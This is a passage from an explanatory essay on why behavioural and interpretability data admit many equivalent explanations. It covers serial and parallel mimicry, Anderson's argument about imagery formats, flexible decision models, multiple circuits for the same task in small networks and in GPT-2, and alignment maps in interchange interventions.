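| Serial, finishes both | 2.000 | 1.500 | 1.500 | 1.000 | 0 |
| Parallel, finishes both | 1.500 | 1.167 | 1.167 | 0.750 | −0.083 |
| Parallel, stops at the first | 0.500 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.250 | +0.083 |

In the serial system, slowing y adds half a second to the response time whether x is fast or slow. In the parallel system that waits for both to finish, slowing y adds 0.417 seconds when x is fast but only 0.333 when x is slow, since part of the delay to y passes while the system is still waiting for x. If the system stops at the first completion, slowing y adds 0.083 seconds when x is fast and 0.167 when x is slow, because a fast x is more likely to finish before y.

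This is compatible with the exact mimic. In each of the four conditions taken alone, a serial system still matches the parallel one perfectly. When both items are fast, the serial system takes x first half the time and runs its first stage at a rate of 4. When x is slow and y is fast, it has to take x first only a third of the time and run its first stage at a rate of 3. Its rate for y when y comes first therefore drops from 4 to 3, even though the experimenter changed nothing about y. Selective influence restricts how a model may change between conditions, and it rules out this change. Without that restriction, the serial mimic also produces a contrast of −0.083.

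A negative contrast is therefore evidence against the combination of serial processing and selective influence, so a researcher can keep serial processing by giving up selective influence. Experimenters cannot directly verify selective influence, though they can look for signs that it has failed. Townsend and Liu (2022), in *Varieties of Selective Influence*, distinguish several forms of the assumption and ask what each implies for identifying a system. Interchange interventions on neural networks depend on a similar assumption, that the swapped activity carries the intended variable and no other.

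A contrast of zero also needs careful interpretation. Sternberg began using additive effects as evidence for separate serial stages in 1969, and many later studies found such effects. Townsend questions the statistical power of some of these studies. If an experiment is too small to detect an interaction of 83 milliseconds, the effects will appear additive for all three systems in the table.

### From means to whole distributions

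The mean contrast leaves some systems tied. A serial system that responds after its first item also has a contrast of zero, provided that the manipulations don't affect the order. In 1995, Townsend and Nozawa showed how to separate more systems by using the full distribution of reaction times. The survivor function S(t) is the share of trials on which the person has not yet responded at time t, and the survivor interaction contrast is

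SIC(t) = S_ss(t) − S_sf(t) − S_fs(t) + S_ff(t).

The area under a survivor function equals the mean reaction time, so the total area under the survivor interaction contrast (SIC), counting parts below zero as negative, equals the mean interaction contrast (MIC).

For independent parallel processes, a few lines of algebra give the sign. Let X_s and X_f be the probabilities that x is still unfinished at time t in its slow and fast versions, and define Y_s and Y_f likewise. If the system stops at the first completion, it has not responded only when both items are unfinished, which has probability X × Y. The four terms then factor:

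SIC(t) = (X_s − X_f) × (Y_s − Y_f).

If the slow version is always at least as likely to be unfinished as the fast one, both brackets are positive or zero at every time, and so is the contrast. If the system must finish both items, the probability that it has not responded is X + Y − XY. In the contrast, the X and Y terms cancel, leaving the same product with a minus sign. Neither result requires exponential durations. With the rates from the table, the product is (e^(−t) − e^(−2t))², which peaks at 0.0625 after 0.69 seconds, and the area under it is 0.083.

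A serial system that finishes both items usually has a negative contrast at short times and a positive one at long times, and the negative and positive areas cancel. With the same rates, the contrast is −0.059 at one second and +0.022 at three. The method also covers coactive processing, in which the system merges the two sources of information before it processes them.

| System | MIC | SIC |
|---|---|---|
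| Serial, stops after one item | 0 | zero at all times |
| Serial, finishes both | 0 | negative, then positive |
| Parallel, stops at the first | positive | positive |
| Parallel, finishes both | negative | negative |
| Coactive | positive | briefly negative, then positive |

These patterns hold for whole families of models, so one experiment can eliminate a family without fitting any parameters. *Parametric supplements to systems factorial analysis* (Cox and Criss, 2019) lists what the method requires besides selective influence. Each person must complete hundreds of trials in each condition, because estimating a distribution takes far more data than estimating a mean. People must make few errors, since many of the measures use only correct responses and errors may come from another process, such as guessing. They must also do the task the same way throughout. Someone who starts by searching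 memory and later learns the answers by heart produces a mixture of two systems, and the contrast for that mixture may match neither system's.

Cox and Criss argue that much research on memory and decisions cannot meet these requirements. Their alternative can work with as few as three trials per person in each condition because it pools data across people and assumes a particular model of how evidence builds up. It compares only parallel systems with one another, so it cannot distinguish serial from parallel systems.

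### Anderson's argument about mental images

In the 1970s, psychologists were also arguing about the format of mental images. Some held that people store what they imagine in a spatial, picture-like form, and others that they store it as propositions, which are abstract statements that can be true or false. The picture theorists' best-known evidence came from experiments in which people judged whether a tilted letter was normal or mirror-reversed. They took longer the further the letter was from upright, as though they were turning a picture in the mind.

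John Anderson had earlier defended propositions. But Anderson (1978), in *The Status of Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery*, argues that no behavioural experiment could settle which format mental images take, because any change in the assumed format can be offset by a change in the process that reads it.

1. A format by itself predicts no behaviour. A theory must also say how the mind encodes a stimulus into an internal state (E), how it transforms one state into another (T) and how it turns a state into a response (D). Experiments test the package.
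2. Behavioural data consist of stimuli, responses and the times between them. Nobody observes the internal states.
3. Suppose that a second format preserves every distinction that the first one makes. Then there is a one-to-one function f that translates each state in the first format into a state in the second, and a computable inverse, f⁻¹, that translates it back. The second theory encodes each stimulus as the translation of the first theory's state.
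4. Give the second theory the transformation T* = f·T·f⁻¹, read from right to left: translate back into the first format, apply the first theory's transformation, and translate the result forward again. Give it the decoding D* = D·f⁻¹. Whenever the first theory goes from one state to another, the second goes from the translation of the one to the translation of the other, and it ends with the same response.
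5. The second theory can also match the first one's reaction times if its operations are fast enough for each translated step to take as long as the original.

Anderson concludes that behaviour alone cannot separate the two theories. The third premise requires only that each format can record everything the other does. Anderson assumes that a sufficiently complete list of propositions can record everything in a picture, and adds that the picture theorists concede this.

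The letter experiment illustrates the construction. In Anderson's picture model, the mind holds the letter as a grid of filled and empty squares, turns the grid by a small angle at each step, and compares it with a stored letter once it is upright. In the propositional model, the mind holds a list that gives the letter's orientation and the length and angle of each stroke, and it changes the orientation by the same small angle at each step. If a step covers 10 degrees, a letter tilted by 90 degrees takes nine steps in either model.

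Two picture theorists, Kosslyn and Pomerantz, had objected that nothing in a propositional system requires it to go through the intermediate angles. It could turn a letter upside down in one step by exchanging "left" with "right" and "top" with "bottom". Anderson answered that nothing in a picture system requires this either. A computer can turn a grid by 180 degrees as easily as by one, so gradual rotation is an extra assumption in both theories. This seems right, and it means the reaction times are evidence that some record of orientation changes gradually, whatever its format.

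Anderson also accepts that two models whose steps correspond so closely may hardly count as different, which would make many of the paired theories closer to notational variants than to rivals. The models would still differ physically, and Anderson allows that physiological evidence could decide between them, but doubts that neuroscience will soon supply it. Researchers who study neural networks can inspect a network's internal states, so the argument does not apply to them directly. However, f works much like an alignment map, since both translate between two descriptions of an internal state without losing information.

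### Replies to Anderson

Hayes-Roth (1978), in *Distinguishing theories of representation*, replied that Anderson's theorem does not support Anderson's conclusions. The paper disputes, among other things, the assumption that an invertible function connects the states of rival theories. For example, a picture of a lamp beside a chair shows the lamp on one side or the other, but the proposition "the lamp is beside the chair" fits both arrangements, so no function can recover the picture from the proposition. The format therefore affects what people can do, because a person who had stored only the proposition could not later say which side the lamp was on.

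Anderson's theorem does not apply to this pair, because the proposition fails to preserve a distinction. If the theorist adds "on the left", the two models match again. The theorem covers formats that can each record everything in the other. In an actual theory of memory, however, people may record less, and experiments can test the predictions of such a theory.

Hayes-Roth also denied that a propositional model deserves as much credit as a picture model just because someone can build it to fit the same data. Anderson had partly anticipated this in his 1978 paper. He argued that a successful prediction supports the combination of format and process that produced it, but not the format alone, since the same format with another process would have predicted something else.

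Zenon Pylyshyn, a leading opponent of picture theories, also rejected Anderson's claim. He wanted evidence about the steps between stimulus and response. According to *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm*, he regarded "relative complexity evidence", which concerns how the effort of a task varies with the input, as the main way to choose between programs that behave alike.

Anderson's premise about time matters here because the mimic has to translate back, transform and translate forward in the time that the original theory needs for the transformation alone. If translation takes longer for letters with more strokes, speeding up every operation by the same factor will not remove the difference. The mimic would have to run faster on complicated letters than on simple ones, by exactly enough to offset the longer translation. Anderson allows such adjustments because nobody knows how fast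 the brain's basic operations are. If researchers could independently establish what those operations are and how long they take, they could no longer choose the speeds to fit, and many mimics would fail.

Anderson answered both critics the following year, in *Further arguments concerning representations for mental imagery* (1979). The original paper already contains a partial answer to the objection about timing. It uses the sequence f·T·f⁻¹ only to prove that some matching process exists, and a simpler process may produce the same result. In the letter example, the propositional model only has to change an angle, so it never translates anything into a grid. This answers the objection for rotating letters, but other cases may not have a simple substitute.

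The 1978 paper describes a case in which mimicry requires a questionable assumption. Some experiments had suggested that people match complicated shapes as quickly as simple ones, but take longer to match verbal material as it becomes more complicated. A theory with a single propositional format can reproduce this pattern only by assuming that the mind processes verbal material more slowly than it could, which Anderson calls "outrageously inefficient". Anderson thinks efficiency might therefore show that people use two formats, but not what either format is.

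Anderson still wanted psychologists to build models. A model with many equivalents can fail to fit the data, and then all its equivalents fail too. Anderson judged that no pictorial or propositional model yet accounted for the existing data on imagery, so finding one that did would be more useful than deciding between pictures and propositions in general.

### Models that can fit anything

Mimicry can also arise when a class of models is flexible enough to fit every possible result. Jones and Dzhafarov (2014), in *Unfalsifiability and Mutual Translatability of Major Modeling Schemes for Choice Reaction Time*, examined two popular kinds of model for quick decisions, such as whether a cloud of dots is drifting left or right. In both, evidence builds up until it reaches a threshold and triggers a response. In a diffusion model, the evidence fluctuates randomly as it builds up. In a linear ballistic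 accumulator, each possible response has its own tally, which rises at a steady rate that varies from trial to trial, and the first tally to reach its threshold determines the response.

Modellers have to specify how these speeds vary, and they usually treat the shape of the distribution as a technical detail. Jones and Dzhafarov showed that without restrictions on the distributions, either kind of model can fit any pattern of choices and reaction times.

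A simplified accumulator model shows why. Its threshold is 1, so a tally climbing at speed v reaches it after 1/v seconds. Suppose a person answers "left" after exactly 0.5 seconds on 60% of trials, and "right" after exactly 0.8 seconds on the rest. The model fits these data if the left and right tallies have speeds of 2 and 1 on the first kind of trial, and 0.5 and 1.25 on the second. On the first kind, left arrives after 0.5 seconds, before right, which would take 1 second. On the second, right arrives after 0.8 seconds, before left, which would take 2 seconds. The modeller can fit any data perfectly in this way, by working out the required speeds from the observed times, so the fit is no evidence that the person has any tallies.

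Selective influence, which distinguished serial from parallel models, is little help here. Jones and Dzhafarov found that assumptions about which manipulation affects which parameter ruled nothing out, except for the assumption that telling people to favour speed or accuracy leaves the rate of accumulation unchanged. They considered that assumption doubtful. They concluded that the models' predictions come from the assumed distributions and not from the idea of evidence accumulating to a threshold.

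*The falsifiability of actual decision-making models* (2014), a reply in the same journal, accepts the mathematics but calls the result unsurprising, since a model with arbitrarily flexible distributions would fit anything. It says this is why nobody had proposed such a model in over half a century of work on decision-making models. It also rejects the claim that existing models owe their success to their distributional assumptions.

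The models in use are much narrower. *A method, framework, and tutorial for efficiently simulating models of decision-making* describes the standard diffusion model as having seven parameters. Four are the average rate of accumulation, the threshold, the starting point and the non-decision time, which is the time taken by everything other than the decision. The other three set how much the rate, the starting point and the non-decision time vary between trials. The rate follows a normal distribution, while the starting point and the non-decision time follow uniform ones.

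Even one such restriction makes a model testable. Suppose a single tally has a threshold of 1, and its speed follows a normal distribution with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5. Half the responses take less than 0.5 seconds, and about 16% take less than 0.4, because their speeds are above 2.5. With the threshold set at 1, these two figures fix the mean and standard deviation, so nothing can be adjusted to fit the slow responses. About 16% of speeds are below 1.5, so about 16% of responses must take longer than 0.667 seconds. If the slowest 16% in the data began at 0.6 seconds instead, this model would be wrong.

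But that failure would not show which part of the model was wrong. The speeds might follow some other distribution, or there might be no tally. A good fit likewise does not show which part of the model is responsible for it, and the reply does not answer this part of Jones and Dzhafarov's criticism. Accumulation is better supported if a single choice of distributions, fixed in advance, keeps predicting the results of new experiments than if modellers choose the distributions again for each one.

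## How many explanations one network admits

Psychologists cannot list every mental process that would fit their data, but researchers can come close to listing every explanation that fits a very small neural network, because they can test every circuit and many candidate algorithms one at a time. Méloux and colleagues did this with multilayer perceptrons with two inputs and two hidden layers, which they trained to compute logic gates such as AND, OR and XOR.

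### An exhaustive search of an XOR network

Their main example is a network with three neurons in each hidden layer that computes XOR without errors. They searched it for explanations in both of the usual ways, one starting with circuits and the other with algorithms.

The circuits-first search ran every subgraph that connects the inputs to the output as its own network, with everything else removed. Of these, 85 still computed XOR perfectly. The search then looked for ways to interpret each of the 85 as a combination of logic gates. An interpretation sets a boundary for each neuron, counts activations above it as 1 and those below it as 0, and names the gate that relates the neuron's values to those of the neurons feeding into it. If a neuron's activations allow several boundaries or gates, each choice gives a different interpretation. The circuits had an average of 535.8 interpretations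 each, or about 45,500 in total.

The algorithms-first search tested two formulas for XOR, placing their intermediate variables in every possible group of neurons. It found 159 mappings with an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 1, not counting any that a broader mapping already covered. Each formula fitted in several places. A researcher who stopped at the first success in either search would have reported only one of many explanations.

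### How many of the explanations are rivals

Some of these explanations barely differ. For another XOR network, Méloux and colleagues list all 24 interpretations of a single circuit. In some of them, one second-layer neuron computes the OR of two first-layer neurons, and in others it copies the first. These gates give different results only when the first neuron is 0 and the second is 1, which never happens because the first computes "NOT (a AND b)" and the second computes "NOT (a OR b)". If we count interpretations as the same when they give every neuron the same value on every input, only six of the 24 are distinct.

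A researcher could still test OR against copying by pasting the second neuron's activity from a run on (0, 0) into a run on (1, 1), which creates the missing combination. The circuits-first search checked interpretations only against runs without such interventions, which helps explain why it found so many more explanations than the other search.

The algorithms-first search of the same network was more selective. Only four of the 56 XOR formulas it covered had any perfect mapping. All four are built from "a OR b" and "a AND b", or their negations. Two are the relabelled pair described earlier, and the other two add a redundant step. Together the four have 12 perfect mappings, because either of two first-layer neurons can serve as "a OR b" and either of two second-layer neurons can carry the extra step. One could fairly describe the network as running a single algorithm with some redundancy.

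In other ways the counts are too low. The circuits-first search assigned each gate to a single neuron, so it missed every interpretation that spreads a gate over several. Both searches considered only logic gates, although a network might also compute XOR by adding its inputs and checking the sum.

### Larger networks and more gates

Méloux and colleagues then repeated the searches on many networks with different random starting weights. For networks trained on a single gate, increasing the size of each hidden layer from two neurons to five raised the median number of explanations from 38 to 910,000 in the circuits-first search and from 8 to 3,700 in the algorithms-first search. These medians exclude networks in which a search found nothing. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one perfect mapping.

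The true totals for the circuits-first search are even higher, because the search covered only circuits that leave out more than 30% of the network. A network with five neurons per hidden layer has 40 connections and about a trillion possible subsets of them, too many to search in full.

Training one network on several gates at once had the opposite effect. With three neurons per hidden layer, the counts from both searches fell as the number of gates rose from one to four, then showed no clear change from four to six. The counts may have fallen because a network that needs its neurons for several tasks has less capacity left to support alternative explanations of any one task.

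Training the networks to a very low error did not solve the problem. Slightly fewer algorithms passed, but the number of mappings per algorithm stayed about the same. Méloux and colleagues even found several explanations in untrained networks whose random weights happened to compute a logic gate.

They also trained a network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s. It has 784 inputs, two hidden layers of 128 neurons, then three layers of three neurons and one output. They could search only the small final part, from the first three-neuron layer onwards, and found 3,209 circuits that reproduce its behaviour. Any working circuit for the first part can connect to any of these, so the whole network has either no working circuit or at least 3,209.

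This shows that the problem is not limited to logic gates, but it is weak evidence that language models have it too. A network with two binary inputs has only 16 pairs of base and source, which leaves few chances to tell explanations apart. A language task offers far more inputs. Networks with several gates also had fewer explanations, which suggests that a network that must compute more may admit fewer. Méloux and colleagues accept that larger models may not have the problem, but argue that anyone who expects this should show why it would disappear.

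### Why researchers cannot enumerate the circuits of a language model

The search cannot be repeated on a language model to check the result, because there are too many possible circuits. The XOR network with three neurons per hidden layer has 18 connections and therefore 262,144 subsets of them. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI language model that interpretability researchers often study, has about 32,500 connections between its components, so the number of subsets has nearly 10,000 digits.

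A cleverer method might avoid checking every subset, but it could still be slow on some networks. Finding a smallest circuit is NP-hard, according to work by Federico Adolfi, Martina Vilas and Todd Wareham that Sun and Toneva cite. A method that was fast on every network would therefore also give fast solutions to many other problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly, such as finding the shortest route through many cities. Listing all the working circuits can be harder still, because the list may be too long to write down.

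NP-hardness concerns the worst case, so it does not prevent researchers from finding small circuits that work. They use shortcuts, such as scoring each connection separately, but these do not guarantee that the circuit they find is the smallest or the only one. Finding a second circuit that works is enough to show that the first is not unique.

### Two circuits for the same task in GPT-2

In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) looked for such alternatives in GPT-2. Their main example was indirect object identification. Given the text "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", the model should continue with "Mary". They counted an answer as correct if the model gave the right name a higher probability than the other name, so guessing would score 50%.

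Their circuits consist of connections, or edges, between attention heads, perceptron blocks, the input and the output. To test a circuit, they set the signal on every edge outside it to zero. They call a circuit that passes this strict test a "sheaf".

Each edge has an adjustable score that determines whether it belongs to the circuit, and gradient descent tunes all the scores together to minimise

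task error + λ₁ × size + λ₂ × incompleteness + λ₃ × overlap.

The λs set the weight of each term. Incompleteness depends on how well the model still performs the task without the circuit's edges. The new term, overlap, penalises edges that an earlier search selected. The first search runs without it, and in each later search it favours a circuit made of other edges.

This produced two circuits with 100% accuracy. Circuit A has 1,158 edges and circuit B has 1,289, each less than 4% of the total. They share 96 of the 2,351 edges that belong to at least one of them, an overlap of 4.1%. Two random sets of these sizes would share only about 46 edges, although Chen and colleagues call the overlap close to chance. On eight other tests, mostly of grammar, the two circuits scored between 91% and 100% and overlapped by 5% to 11%.

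The penalty is only one reason that the circuits differ. Chen and colleagues also ran 20 searches without it, each from a different random starting point. Of the 6,560 edges that appeared in at least one of the resulting circuits, only 20 appeared in all of them, compared with 11 of 7,382 with the penalty. A different method, which removes edges one at a time, gave different circuits when it visited the attention heads within a layer in a different order.

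How much circuits overlap also depends on what they have to reproduce. With a third method, circuits that only had to rank the right name above a wrong one overlapped by as little as 6%. When they had to match the model's probabilities for every possible next word, the lowest overlap was 34%.

### How separate the two circuits are

Circuits that share few edges can still use many of the same components. GPT-2 small has only 144 attention heads and 12 perceptron blocks, so two circuits with more than 1,100 edges each could run through nearly all the same ones. A researcher who describes a mechanism by listing its attention heads might then describe both circuits the same way.

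The incompleteness results also suggest that A and B are not independent. When Chen and colleagues removed A's edges from the full model, 1,193 of B's 1,289 edges remained, but accuracy fell to 46%. Removing B's edges had almost the same effect. If each circuit could do the task within the full model without the other, accuracy should have stayed high. Either both circuits depend on some of the 96 edges they share, or the thousands of edges outside both circuits interfere.

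A further experiment supports the first possibility. Chen and colleagues kept only the edges shared by many of their circuits, and found that 11 edges were enough for over 90% accuracy. They then tried every subset of the 11 and found that three edges alone reached 86.7%. The three edges form a chain from the input to the perceptron block in the first layer, then to one attention head in the eleventh layer, then to the output.

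They removed these edges from the full model in every combination:

| Edges removed from the full model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Any one of the three | 99.8–99.9% |
| Any two of the three | 31.3–31.6% |
| All three | 31.2% |

Chen and colleagues correctly conclude that no single edge is indispensable, but the edges matter a great deal as a group. Cutting one edge already breaks the chain, so if the edges mattered only as a chain, cutting a second should have made no difference. It did make a difference, so the edges must also contribute to other routes through the model.

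When Chen and colleagues removed all three edges from the circuits they had found, average accuracy fell to 52.3%. New searches that could not use any of the three found no circuit with an accuracy above 80%. They argue, however, that even as a group the edges are dispensable if the task is split into sentences where the answer is the first name mentioned, as in the example above, and sentences where it is the second. For each type alone, the search found small circuits that worked well without the three edges. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because if the answer is always the first name, a circuit can get every sentence right by copying that name, without identifying the indirect object.

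### Alternatives or backups

Earlier researchers had found redundancy in language models. Kevin Wang and colleagues, who introduced the task in 2022, reported that GPT-2 has backup attention heads, which do little in ordinary runs but take over if someone disables the heads that normally supply the name. McGrath and colleagues described a similar "hydra effect" in 2023.

Chen and colleagues say that their circuits are active while the model runs normally, so the redundancy is not a response to damage. However, testing circuit A alone means zeroing about 96% of the model's edges, which could increase the role of components that do little in a normal run. The test shows that A is sufficient under that condition, but not how much A contributes when the rest of the model is running.

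They also give a theoretical argument that such circuits should exist. If each edge adds a small amount to an answer's score, a large model has so many subsets of edges that some will reach nearly the same total while sharing few edges. Suppose six edges add 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 points to the score for "Mary", and 9 points are enough for "Mary" to win. The edges worth 4 and 5 are sufficient, and so are the edges worth 3 and 6.

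This argument seems sound, but it weakens the claim that the circuits are competing mechanisms. The full model in this example adds up all six contributions, so each pair of edges is part of that sum rather than an alternative to it.

### Circuits that differ but transfer

Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, tested whether circuits with different edges do different things. They used five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The task was to copy a word. Each prompt contained five words, a target word, ten unrelated words and then the same five words again, and the model was supposed to respond with the target.

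They varied only how common the words were in the model's training data, using four frequency bands and a control condition that mixed them. Each of these five conditions had three separate sets of prompts, which gave 15 circuits per model and 75 in total. For each circuit, they pruned edges that had little effect on the model's output.

The circuits looked specialised, but they varied much more within bands than between them. Circuits from the same band overlapped more than circuits from different bands in all five models, and in the four larger models the circuits for rare words were bigger. In the largest model, the average overlap was 0.385 for two circuits from the same band and 0.366 for two from different bands.

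They then tested each circuit on the other bands. The largest model's circuits averaged 88% accuracy on their own band and 86% on the others. In the four larger models, the edges that appeared in at least three of the five conditions recovered about 99% of the performance gap between the edges common to all five and a full circuit.

They also measured how far the other edges are specialised. Starting from the edges common to all five conditions, they added edges particular to one band and compared the gain in accuracy on that band with the gain on the others:

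transfer efficiency = average gain on the other bands / gain on the same band.

In the largest model, the gains were 0.733 and 0.756, for an efficiency of 0.97. The lowest efficiency was 0.81, in the smallest model. In every model, the gain on the same band equals the whole gap between the common edges and a full circuit, so the added edges may include some that several bands share. Even if they do, the result still shows that the added edges help all bands about equally.

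The largest model was an exception. Its circuits for common words scored only 72% on rare words, while its circuits for rare words scored 92% on common ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this difference to size, since the circuits for rare words are larger and contain most of the edges in the circuits for common words. The difference did not appear in a second task, on subject–verb agreement, where the edges again transferred well, with efficiencies of 0.94 to 0.99.

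They also used interchange interventions, copying the activity at the final position of a prompt from one band into a prompt from another. In the four larger models, IIA was at least 0.94 whether or not the bands matched. The swaps worked best in late layers, where the activity may already contain the answer. The result is therefore good evidence that the models represent the answer the same way for rare and common words, but weaker evidence that they find it the same way.

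### A control with two real mechanisms

To check that the test could detect a difference, Bayat Makou and colleagues built a case where they knew one existed. They trained ten small transformers on prompts that begin with one of two cues. After the first cue, the model has to find an earlier occurrence of a word in the prompt and copy the word that followed it. After the second, it has to ignore the rest of the prompt and answer from a fixed table of word pairs memorised in training. Two prompts that differ only in the cue can have different correct answers.

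Seven models learned both rules. Before searching for circuits, the researchers disabled parts of these models to check that the two rules relied on different components. In six of them, disabling the attention heads in the last three layers impaired copying but not memory, and disabling the perceptron blocks in those layers did the reverse.

They then ran the same procedure as before on these six models.

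| Comparison | Overlap of edges | Transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Same rule, different prompts | 0.789 | 0.999 (ratio of accuracies) |
| Different rules | 0.211 | −0.056 (transfer efficiency) |

Edges specific to one rule did not help on the other, so the procedure can detect two mechanisms as separate as these. It might still miss mechanisms that share most of their components in a trained language model. It also treats an edge as one unit across the whole prompt, so it could miss cases where two conditions use the same edge at different positions.

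The study also found that the way researchers test a circuit can hide differences. Many studies keep every outgoing edge of a selected component, including those the search rejected. For the edges common to all five conditions, this looser test raised accuracy by 0.22 to 0.85, depending on the model. A set of edges that fails when run alone can therefore look like a complete circuit.

### When different circuits are different explanations

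Two circuits with different edges conflict only if someone claims that each is the only place where the computation happens, or that they implement different algorithms. Otherwise, they may be partial descriptions of the same mechanism.

The overlap between two circuits is a poor guide to whether they explain the same task. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) compared circuits for six tasks in five language models, using two methods to score the importance of each component. Circuits that the two methods found for the same task overlapped by 0.23 on average, while circuits that one of the methods found for different tasks overlapped by 0.56. With that method, disabling another task's circuit reduced accuracy on a task almost as much as disabling the task's own circuit.

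Transfer is more informative, especially when it fails. In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) made 32 variants of four tasks by changing features such as the sentence structure or the number of people mentioned. They compared circuits for 136 pairs of variants across three models. Each circuit worked on the other variant in 43 pairs, only one did in 86, and neither did in seven.

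One of the tasks was to recall which object is in which box. In one model, a circuit found with questions about the first object scored 0.93 on those questions but 0.27 on questions about the eighth. A score of 1 means the circuit matches the full model. It would be hard to call this circuit a sample of a single mechanism that handles both kinds of question. Word frequency, by contrast, may make little difference to how a model copies words.

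Successful transfer is harder to interpret, because one circuit can contain two mechanisms. Rai and colleagues showed this by mixing addition problems with the questions about boxes. In an 8-billion-parameter model, the addition circuit scored −0.17 on the box questions, and the box circuit scored 0.12 on addition. But a circuit found using an equal mixture of both tasks scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the box questions. Of its edges, 28% were in both separate circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit and 55% only in the box circuit. A researcher who had only the mixed circuit and its scores could easily have taken it for one mechanism.

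The case for a single mechanism is therefore strongest when circuits transfer in both directions, repeated searches under one condition vary about as much as searches under different conditions, and disabling a component does not impair performance under one condition while sparing it under the other. Bayat Makou and colleagues have the first two kinds of evidence for most of their models, although circuits transferred less well from common to rare words. They acknowledge that their data cannot rule out several independent pathways inside the model, and that settling this would require disabling several circuits in turn.

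### Comparing networks without naming their algorithm

If one network admits many explanations, comparing two networks by a single explanation of each may be misleading. Sun and Toneva instead compare families of networks that should share an algorithm, whatever that algorithm is, so they don't have to choose an explanation.

Their procedure takes two networks, N1 and N2, and repeats the following steps:

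1. Make a variant of each network by changing or disabling components that do not affect the behaviour. The variant should still run the same algorithm as the original.
2. Record the internal activity of the networks and their variants on the same inputs.
3. Measure how well a linear function can predict one network's activity from another's, in both directions. The better the predictions, the closer the two networks are.
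4. Score a point if N1 is at least as close to its own variant as it is to N2, and another point if N2 is at least as close to its own variant as it is to N1.

If s is the total number of points after n rounds, the result is

congruity = 1 − |s/n − 1|.

If the two networks share an algorithm, N2 should be about as close to N1 as N1's own variant is, so each comparison is like a coin toss. The average score is then about one point per round, and congruity is near 1. If they run different algorithms, each network is nearly always closer to its own variant, so the average score is about two points and congruity is near 0. An average of 1.4 points would give a congruity of 0.6.

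Sun and Toneva first tried this on networks whose algorithms they knew, namely the six sorting and counting procedures described earlier. One sorts the list and checks that odd and even numbers alternate. Another replaces each number with the count of smaller numbers in the list, then looks for duplicates. Sun and Toneva wrote each procedure as a program, converted it into a transformer and trained the 100 variants to respond to interventions in the same way. These networks had two to six layers and varied widely in size, so a similar design cannot explain why networks with the same procedure scored high. The intermediate scores among the sorting procedures suggest that the method also detects shared steps.

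Sun and Toneva then studied indirect object identification in GPT-2 and Pythia models with 85 million to 2.9 billion parameters. Earlier studies had concluded that two sizes of GPT-2 use the same circuit for this task, and that the Pythia models share a different one. For each model, they made ten variants by replacing the activity of attention heads outside the known circuit, and compared the models on 200 sentences. Congruity averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. This matches the earlier studies, although two pairs of models from different families scored higher than expected, and it is unclear why.

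The high scores within families are impressive because the alternative candidate for each model's closest match was a slightly altered copy of that model. The low scores between families are harder to interpret because models in the same family also learned from similar text, which could make their internal activity more alike whatever algorithm they run.

The theory behind the method makes several assumptions. The two networks must give similar outputs on the task. A small change to a circuit must cause only a limited change in the recorded activity, and the activity must have a simple linear relationship to the output. Sun and Toneva then prove that

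ε ≥ (d − c) / (L + 1).

Here ε is the distance between the two algorithms' sets of possible implementations, and d is the measured distance between the networks' activity. L is the largest factor by which a change in a circuit can be magnified in the activity, and c covers the approximation errors and any difference in outputs. If d is 0.5, c is 0.1 and L is 3, the two sets must be at least 0.1 apart. If the assumptions hold, networks whose activity differs enough therefore cannot share an algorithm.

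The reverse inference, from similar activity to similar algorithms, is less secure. It holds only if the implementations of each algorithm are also similar to one another. If an algorithm is specified so loosely that very different networks count as implementing it, similar activity is weak evidence that two networks share it.

The method also depends on finding components that don't matter. Sun and Toneva point out that this is much easier than finding a smallest circuit, because researchers can test each component separately. But a variant that disables several components that seem unimportant separately may no longer run the original algorithm. Removing any one of the three edges in GPT-2 had almost no effect, but removing any two ruined the model's performance. Researchers therefore also need to test the components together.

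## How flexible mappings let rival algorithms pass the same test

The exhaustive searches of small XOR networks looked for each variable only in groups of whole neurons. Distributed alignment search allows more flexible alignment maps, and the more flexible the map, the more algorithms can pass the test.

An interchange intervention tests an algorithm and an alignment map together, so a correct algorithm can fail the test because the map is wrong, as in the network with the 20-degree rotation. A flexible enough map can also let a wrong algorithm pass. Anderson made a similar argument about mental images when he said that a change in process can offset any change in their assumed format.

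### One network, two maps

One XOR network has a single hidden layer of two neurons, which copy the inputs a and b. It outputs 1 if the two activations differ by more than 0.5, and 0 otherwise. It never computes "a AND b", the second variable of Algorithm A, or "NOT a AND b", the second variable of Algorithm B. Yet one alignment map makes A pass all 16 swaps of its second variable, and another does the same for B.

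Both maps start by giving the four natural activity patterns new coordinates.

| Input | Activity | New coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (1, 1) |
| (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (2, 2) |
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (3, 3) |
| (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (4, 4) |

Either coordinate now identifies the input by itself. We can let the first coordinate stand for the algorithm's second variable and leave the second coordinate unassigned. Swapping the variable from the source (0, 1) into the base (0, 0) then gives the coordinates (2, 1). No input produces these coordinates, so we can choose which activity they stand for.

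For this swap, A predicts an output of 0 and B predicts 1. The map for A can have (2, 1) stand for the activity (0.01, 0). These two activations are nearly equal, so the network outputs 0. The map for B can have (2, 1) stand for (0.01, 1), and the network then outputs 1. The other 11 swaps between different inputs also lead to unused coordinates, so each map can assign them activities that produce the outputs its explanation predicts. Both explanations therefore score an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 1 on these swaps, in the same layer of the same network, although their predictions differ on six of the 16.

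Both maps can be smooth, since a smooth invertible function of the plane can send any finite set of points to any other set of the same size. But to decide where (2, 1) should go, we first had to work out what the algorithm would output for that base and source, so the map now performs the algorithm's computation.

### The theorem

Sutter and colleagues prove that such a map exists for any algorithm that solves the task and any network that meets five assumptions:

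1. The possible inputs are countable, meaning that one could number them in a list, even an endless one.
2. Different inputs always produce different activity, in every layer.
3. For every layer and every possible answer, some activity in that layer makes the network score that answer above all others.
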